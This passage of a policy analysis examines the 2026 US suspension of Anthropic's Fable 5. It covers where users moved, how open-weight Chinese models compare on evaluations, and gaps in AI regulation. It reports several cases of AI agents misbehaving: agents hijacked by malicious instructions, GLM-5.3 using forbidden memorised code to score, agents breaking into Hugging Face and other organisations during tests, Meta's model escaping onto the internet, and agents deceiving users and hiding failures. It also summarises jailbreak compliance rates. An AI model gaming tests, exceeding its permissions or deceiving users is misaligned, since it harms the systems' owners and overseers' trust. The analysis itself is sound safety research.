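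The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. When Fable 5 came back the next day, most subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to buy credits to use it.

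### What 297 developers did

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, can add a line to a developer's work crediting the model used. These lines are visible in public pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub (a pull request is a proposed change to a software project). Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during the three days it was available, and followed their work from 26 May to 15 July.

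In those three days, 82.3% of their pull requests with a Claude credit line named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After access returned, 26.9% named Fable 5.

Opus 4.8 was a drop-in replacement for Fable 5, much as BPS was for BPA in receipt paper. It ran in the same tool and came from the same supplier, so a developer who lost Fable 5 could keep working without changing anything else.

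Hua gives several reasons other than developers switching for good that could explain Fable 5's low share after access returned. Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use Fable 5, it had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and the US holiday on 4 July fell in the same fortnight. Labelling also lowered the figure, because about a third of the July pull requests credited Claude without naming a model. One developer with a custom credit line accounted for 82% of those. Among the July pull requests that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%.

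The 82.3% figure is also unusually high. Hua chose developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, when many people were trying it out, and some of that use would have declined even without an order.

### What the developers lost

Hua mainly asked whether a stronger model helps people get more done. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software problems, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Hua measured the share of pull requests that were merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. The control group was 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

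Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate fell by an estimated 0.9 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 0.2. Neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

If the older model does everyday work about as well, most users lose little by going back to it and have little reason to look elsewhere. Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tools tasks that older models can already do. This is plausible, but the merge rate is a weak measure of what a developer gains. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. More than 90% of pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 appeared, so the rate had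 little room to rise. It also doesn't capture time saved, and a developer working on unusually hard problems may have lost much more than the average developer.

### Why the study misses moves to other companies

Hua's data come from Claude's own credit lines, so they would not show whether a developer switched to a model from OpenAI or from Z.ai, a Chinese company, during the suspension. Of the 253 developers who opened any pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one that credited Claude.

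| | Before Fable 5 | Fable 5 available | Suspended | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pull requests crediting Claude | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of those naming Fable 5 | None | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| All pull requests per developer per day | 4.8 | Not reported | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much use could have left Anthropic. While Fable 5 was available, 16.5% of all the developers' pull requests credited Claude, and 82.3% of those credited Fable 5, or about 13.6% of the total. Pull requests crediting Claude but not Fable 5 rose from 2.9% of the total to 6.6% during the suspension. That gain of 3.7 points equals only 27% of the use that Fable 5 lost, so the other 73% could have left Anthropic.

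The other 73% is unaccounted for. Some developers may have kept using Claude without the credit line, moved to a rival or written the code themselves. From these numbers alone, the share that went to other companies could be anywhere from zero to 73%.

The true share is probably closer to the bottom of that range. Claude's credit line was exactly as common during the suspension as before Fable 5 existed. If losing Fable 5 had driven many of these developers to a rival, the credit line should have become less common. Hua also notes that developers did more work with the new model and credited it more often in its first days, so much of the missing 73% may be due to launch enthusiasm wearing off.

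These people had adopted an Anthropic model within three days of its release and published their work openly. Companies that buy AI in bulk for private projects could have behaved quite differently.

### Chinese models' share of American use

The best evidence on users moving between companies comes from services that route requests to many developers' models. Customers of OpenRouter, the best known of these services, can switch models with very little effort. These services measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

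In July, Quartz (2026) reported OpenRouter's figures for American companies, which CNBC had obtained. Chinese models received 4.5% of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the share had reached a new record of 58% by mid-July. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a service similar to OpenRouter and publishes its own figures for open-weight models.

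| | Chinese models' share of US firms' tokens, OpenRouter | Open-weight share of tokens, Vercel | Open-weight share of spending, Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | No figure | No figure |
| April 2026 | 30–46% | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 30–46% | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | Up to 58% | 36% | Nearly 9% |

The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter began at least four months before the government restricted Fable 5. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that by 11 October Chinese models had led American ones across all of OpenRouter's users for 24 weeks in a row, which would put the start of their lead at about the end of April.

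The share also continued to rise after Fable 5 came back. If the suspension had been the main cause, the rise would probably have slowed in July, unless companies that had switched stayed with their new models and others followed them. In the newsletter *The Undercut*, aicentral claims that American firms' use of Chinese models "surged during the blackout", but gives no separate figures for those weeks.

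Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* points out that OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of American business. People who sign up for a service that makes switching between models easy are likely to switch more than others.

### Price, a new model and the suspension

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, within days of the order. In the new model's first full week, its daily tokens on Vercel grew about 27-fold and its customers about 80-fold. A Vercel executive told CNBC that no other model the company tracked in 2026 had spread faster. This growth could have had at least three causes, though it looks like users moving away from a restricted model.

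Apart from restrictions, price is the best-documented reason for users to switch. A million output tokens cost $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, the month of the suspension. Its chief executive said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company had been spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper". Judging by the date alone, a reader would wrongly attribute Lindy's move to the government's order.

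GLM-5.2 was also good enough to attract customers without any restriction on other models. It scored within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one prominent test of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, at about a fifth of the price. On a test of writing business documents, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* rates Fable 5 at 1,587, Opus 4.8 at 1,356 and GLM-5.2 at 1,266. Someone who had lost access to Fable 5 and wanted the best remaining model for that work would therefore have chosen Opus 4.8. Those who chose GLM-5.2 probably cared more about price.

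The suspension may still have contributed, especially by making companies nervous. OpenAI also held back several new models under government pressure in late June, and Quartz reports that the dispute over Anthropic's models left many businesses looking for alternatives. Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, asked, "Who knows what the top model will be in three weeks?" A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so nobody can switch it off remotely. If firms started using Chinese models in case of another order, the effect would continue after Fable 5 returned and could explain part of the July rise. So far, the only evidence for this is a few remarks to reporters.

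OpenRouter and Vercel could answer much of this question with records they presumably hold. They could compare accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that didn't, before and after the suspension. This difference-in-differences comparison would help isolate the suspension's effect, because GLM-5.2's price and release date were the same for both groups. Neither company appears to have published one.

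### Tokens and spending

The move to Chinese models looks larger when measured by tokens than by spending. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June but less than 4% of spending. The average open-weight token therefore cost at most about a tenth as much as the average closed one. Low prices also encourage people to use more tokens, for example on jobs that were not worth running before.

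Open models can gain share without anyone switching to them. Closed models' share of tokens on Vercel fell from 89% in April to 71% in June, but total volume grew by 29% in June alone. Unless volume shrank in May, closed models handled at least as many tokens in June as in April. Some customers surely switched, but new use could account for the whole change in the totals.

In July, open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled to nearly 9%, which Vercel describes as the highest in its index. Low-priced tokens can't fully explain the increase, so customers seem to have started using open-weight models for more expensive work.

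Ramp, which handles business spending, has data on a broader group of firms than the routing services do. Nolan reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for platforms offering open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's lead economist wrote that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, the month after the suspension, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%.

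Fable 5 also made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. Restricting the most capable model therefore affects only a small part of business use, and even if all of that 6% had gone to Chinese models, the totals would hardly have changed. The 6% figure dates from after the suspension, when Fable 5 was expensive and limited for many subscribers, so it may understate how much businesses would otherwise have used it.

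Some large companies have moved particular tasks to different models. Thomson Reuters built its own model on one from the Chinese firm Alibaba and uses it for document reviews that Claude used to do. Its technology chief said that companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Airbnb told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and runs its "limited" Chinese ones only through American providers.

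### When the model refuses

A restriction can push users away even if the model stays available. Developers also limit what their models will do, and each refusal is a restriction on one request.

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, with a larger margin than in any earlier release. To get the suspension lifted, it added a classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

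Hua reports that one in five of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult computing tasks, ended up with Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. These tasks are harder than ordinary work, so the rate was probably lower for most users.

When a classifier blocks a request, Claude normally notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable Claude model, which makes Anthropic's own model the easiest substitute. According to Anthropic's support pages, users can turn this off, in which case the conversation stops until they rewrite the message or choose another model. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those blocked by its biology classifiers. This gives people who do legitimate biology work another reason to try a competitor.

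Secret limits may drive away more users than open refusals do. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Users who suspect hidden limits may stop trusting the model for any task, whereas after an open refusal they can take just that task to another model.

No public figures appear to exist on how often refusals make people switch to another company's model. Anthropic can see when a request goes to Opus 4.8, but not when a user copies the same text into another company's model. A routing service could measure this by checking how often customers send a refused request to a different developer's model within, say, ten minutes.

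### Blocked websites

An older case shows people getting around a restriction on an online service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Google searches and traffic data indicated greater use of tools for getting around internet blocks, such as Tor, which hides a user's location.

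Output may have recovered because developers regained access to ChatGPT, found another tool or managed without one, and two days is a very short period for measuring output. But the increase in bypass tools suggests that some people kept using ChatGPT by another route. This was impossible with Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. If the company had been able to bar only foreign nationals, some would probably have borrowed an American's account.

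The other case concerns American state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare states that had passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months after the laws passed, searches were 51% lower than expected for the largest site that complied, 48% higher for the largest site that didn't, and 24% higher for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state.

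The 51% and 48% changes don't mean that nearly everyone switched, because each is a percentage of a different starting number. The displacement share *s* would be about 0.94 if the two sites began with equal numbers of searches, but about 0.47 if the non-compliant site began with half as many. Searches also measure interest rather than visits, and some people who searched for a VPN may have used it to return to the compliant site.

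The age-verification laws are a better analogy than the Italian block for a rule that responsible AI companies follow and others ignore. But trying another pornography site takes little effort, whereas a business that changes AI models has to test the new one and often rewrite its instructions. Switching is therefore likely to be slower for businesses, though perhaps not for individuals.

### What displacement share the evidence supports

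Hua's developers opened as many pull requests after the suspension as before, so nearly all of their Fable 5 use was replaced by other ways of working, with or without AI. Between 0% and 73% of that use moved to other companies' models, and the share was probably low. There is no comparable estimate for Chinese open-weight models, because their shares on OpenRouter and Vercel reflect price, new releases and new use as well as the suspension.

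When users divide among several substitutes, the formula needs a term for each one. Total harm rises if

*s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ > 1*

where *s₁* and *r₁* are the displacement share and relative harm for an older model from the same company, and *s₂* and *r₂* are those for an open-weight model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 85% of the use moves to an older model that is 80% as harmful, and the other 15% moves to an open-weight one. The older model contributes 0.68, so total harm rises only if the open-weight model is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as the one that the government restricted.

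A broader or longer restriction could produce a much larger *s₂*. Fable 5's users could turn to Opus 4.8 because the order covered only Anthropic's newest models. A rule that covered every advanced closed model would remove that option, and an open-weight model might then be the nearest substitute. Anthropic had said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so customers had good reason to wait. A permanent ban would give them more reason and more time to switch.

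An average across all users may also be the wrong measure. Governments worry about frontier models mainly because a few people might use them for serious harm, such as cyberattacks. An ordinary programmer who loses access to Fable 5 will use whatever is already installed, but a determined attacker will look for the most capable model that doesn't refuse. *s₂* could therefore be close to 1 for attackers even if it is close to zero for everyone else, and usage totals would hardly show it.

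## Are the alternatives to frontier models less evaluated and more dangerous?

The harm from restricting a frontier model depends on how many users switch to alternatives, what those alternatives can do, and what stops people from misusing them. The usual worry is that the alternatives are both less evaluated and more dangerous. These claims need separate evidence, because a product can be thoroughly studied and very harmful, as cigarettes are, or barely studied and fairly safe.

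### How much testing each kind of model gets

Companies that sell leading closed models test them for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results, often in a document called a system card. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. The companies ran these tests themselves, so outsiders had to take much of the work on trust.

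Safety practices vary more among open-weight developers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The French company Mistral had a framework for moderating user input, but no further testing of what its models could do. Without a common standard, one company could release a model that another would judge too dangerous to release.

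Z.ai changed how it handled hacking risk within two months. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests and worked with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

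Government testers have become faster too.

| Model | Developer's release | US government results | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 1 week |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 (weights) | 17 September 2026 | About 3 weeks |

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results four days before the weights were due to be released. By the end of November 2026, at least five outside organisations had published tests of GLM-5.3: CAISI, Anthropic, the research group Epoch AI, and the security companies Irregular and A Security. Only about half a dozen studies had tested BPS when the American receipt maker adopted it, so the best-known open-weight models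 are far from obscure substitutes.

But most of these tests measure hacking, and they cover the version the developer released. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. CAISI tested none of these modified copies, which are probably the least evaluated substitutes.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Someone who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai is therefore using a service that CAISI did not test. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and that these models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss. The committee recommended, among other things, building an American alternative.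 Its warning about ordinary evaluations could also apply to closed models.

Older closed models have the fullest record because their developers tested them before release, customers have since used them for months, and government evaluators repeatedly compare newer models against them.

### What the American government's tests found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers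 used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be noise, but it doesn't show that open weights caused it. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and NIST's announcement gives a single figure for all the American models. Separate figures would help show whether the difference is between open and closed models or between one developer and others.

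Critics also have reason to doubt CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably has a political agenda, and noted that an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap.

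CAISI published much more detail on GLM-5.2. The table gives percentage scores from five of its nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws in Chrome's code engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
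| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but was well behind on hacking and on PortBench. CAISI keeps the PortBench questions private, so developers can't have trained their models on them, but outsiders can't check the benchmark. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test.

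The scores show what each model can do, which is different from what the public can get it to do. CAISI tested versions of the American models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, turned off. Anthropic had also given Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks unaided, only to selected defenders.

CAISI tested safeguards separately, with the American models set up as customers would find them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without a stated bad motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test measured how willingly and in how much detail the model answered, not whether its answers were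 correct, so it can't show how much the model would help someone.

None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones, though this test used only one malicious task. Even so, the result is very different from DeepSeek's in 2025, so a finding about one Chinese open-weight model may not apply to another.

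### How far open-weight models trail

The most careful estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models is in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. UK AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

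UK AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than 7 months.

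The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

Other estimates range more widely. CAISI's September assessment put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index for the same model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models an average of six and a half months behind across dozens of tests of all kinds. These figures measure how long ago leading American or closed models reached the same score,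 so they depend heavily on which tests the researchers choose.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change to the index's method slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, which accounts for some of the gap.

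Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that month that pointed the other way. A Security planted 14 flaws in each of its practice websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, and the other closed models found fewer. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw in 14, and the comparison left out Anthropic's models. The test is reasonable evidence that cheap open-weight models are good at finding ordinary website flaws, but weak evidence that they have caught up in general.

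UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months, at least on one measure. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

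Irregular's results suggest a larger gap. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment with different scenarios. In a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 had drawn on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, so its score partly reflected memory. It also did this in another test that explicitly forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects the scores of both open and closed models.

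### What changes once people can download a model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, add filters, ban accounts and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

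Z.ai built GLM-5.3 with filters, monitoring and training to reject malicious tasks. Critics told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that these safeguards become harder to enforce once people can alter the model or combine it with other tools. People who download a model can switch off the filters that run alongside it and can often undo its training to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

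Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own data, and standard tests often did not detect the change. A business that customises an open-weight model may therefore end up with one that is less safe than the version evaluators tested.

Nobody can recall released weights, so the effects of misjudging how dangerous an open-weight model is will last longer than those of the same mistake about a closed one, much as PFAS pollution persists after a ban.

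Safeguards on leading models are far from complete, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of about 30 frontier models on 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad uses. The models still answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially harmful. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, which the government introduced in the autumn of 2026.)

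### What open weights make safer

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because anyone can download the model, whereas testing Mythos Preview with its safeguards off required access that only Anthropic could grant. Public weights also let independent researchers study a model's internals, as they did with DeepSeek R1, so an open-weight model can become better understood than a closed one of similar ability. That requires someone to do the research, and famous models attract far more interest than the thousands of modified copies.

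People who run a model on their own computers are safe from a shutdown like Fable 5's, and they also keep their data there. A business handling medical or legal records might reasonably judge a self-hosted model less risky, even if its safeguards are weaker.

A less capable model can also do less damage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. These results are preliminary and come from a few benchmarks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

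The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved closed models that their developers had tested heavily. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control.

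The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that extensive evaluation doesn't make a model safe. They are weaker evidence that open-weight models are safer, because the two companies keep records of what their agents do and disclosed what they found, while nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3. The incidents also happened during the companies' own tests, so restricting customers' access would not have prevented them.

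### Estimating relative harm

Relative harm, *r*, differs between deliberate attackers and everyone else. Suppose an attacker who wanted a closed model as capable as Mythos uses GLM-5.3 instead, with nothing left to block any request. If the closed model's safeguards would have let through a share *x* of the attacker's requests, Anthropic's success rates of 12% and 14% give

*r = 12 ÷ (14 × x)*

*r* is about 1.7 if the safeguards let through half of the requests and about 8.6 if they let through a tenth. GLM-5.3 is less harmful than the closed model only if the closed model's safeguards let through more than 86% of requests. The calculation assumes that success in the laboratory translates into harm and that the attacker tries equally often with both models. It also ignores the benefit to defenders, who can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own systems.

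The result for Kimi K3 is the opposite. Its score of zero on ExploitBench would make *r* zero for attacks that depend on running code on the target, however weak its safeguards. The danger from open-weight models can therefore rise sharply when a new release crosses a threshold, as GLM-5.3 seems to have done about a month after Kimi K3 came out.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such thresholds matter less than they seem. He thinks most criminal work isn't held back by any single difficult task, so a private assistant with no guardrails could help with many easier ones. This is opinion, but plausible, and a test of the hardest attacks would not detect that kind of harm.

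Ordinary users are more likely to suffer from errors, hijacked agents and leaked data. GLM-5.2's hijacking results suggest that *r* for them could be close to 1, and self-hosting may reduce the risk to their data. Nobody has compared how often these harms occur at businesses that use open-weight models and at those that use closed ones.

Older closed models are probably less harmful than the frontier models they would replace. Opus 4.8 has looser filters than Fable 5, but it is less capable. It scored 38.1 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The developer of Opus 4.8 can still monitor and withdraw it.

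The judgements of *r* below compare each substitute with a frontier closed model that has its safeguards on.

| Substitute | Evaluation | Safeguards | Capability | Recall | Likely direction of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | Most: developer's tests, outside tests and months of use | Developer runs them, though sometimes with looser filters | Lower | Developer can withdraw it | Below 1 |
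| Downloaded open-weight model | Several outside tests of leading models, mostly on hacking; almost none of modified copies | Users can remove them | About 4 to 9 months behind | Impossible | Above 1 for attackers once the model is capable enough; perhaps near 1 for ordinary users |
| Foreign hosted service | Little, because CAISI tested downloaded copies | Developer can run them, but outsiders know little about how well they work | Similar to the downloaded version | Developer can withdraw it, but the user's own government can't order it to | Uncertain; probably above 1 for sensitive data |

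## Would regulating frontier models backfire? The argument and the policy options

People who warn that regulating frontier AI models would backfire are making five claims:

1. The burden falls mainly on closed frontier models, which are the most heavily tested.
2. Some users leave those models as a result.
3. They move to less-evaluated systems, mostly open-weight models.
4. Those systems do more harm in use.
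5. Total harm therefore rises.

Several writers defended parts of this argument in 2026, but none accepts all of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk around instead of reducing it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to defend open-weight models, which many countries rely on because they can't train their own. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, says the June order against Anthropic pushed users towards Chinese models, but it favors more regulation inside the United States.

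In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) expect countries that depend on foreign models to look for substitutes after such orders. They also think much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy AI, whichever model they use. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that American oversight does not cover open-weight models and concludes that it should.

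### Whom the rules cover and whom they spare

The claim that the burden falls on closed models is truer of American federal policy than of European or Californian law.

| Measure | Main duties | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting for those posing "systemic risk" | Open-source models without systemic risk escape most documentation |
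| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; a published safety framework from the largest developers | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less escape the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Developers below the same revenue line |
| Federal review, under an order of June 2026 | Voluntary 30-day test of hacking ability before release | Open-weight models, apparently |
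| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, outside audit and board oversight | Every company except the six that signed |

The EU exemption does not cover the open-weight models most likely to replace a frontier model, so their developers have the full duties. The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a model such as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost certainly passes that threshold. Gomes finds a bigger gap in the rules for models modified after release. Researchers have undone a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, but EU guidelines make a person who modifies a model responsible for it only if the change is significant. The researchers he cites did this through OpenAI's paid service, so closed models that customers can adapt have the same weakness.

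The revenue thresholds exempt small companies, whether their models are open or closed. California counts the previous year's revenue and includes affiliates, so Alibaba is well above the threshold. A start-up whose sales have only just started growing quickly could release an equally capable model without publishing a safety framework.

The gap in federal review fits the argument best. MacCarthy describes the review programme as secretive, but says it apparently excludes open-weight models after a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a group of technology start-ups. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently have exempted that version from review.

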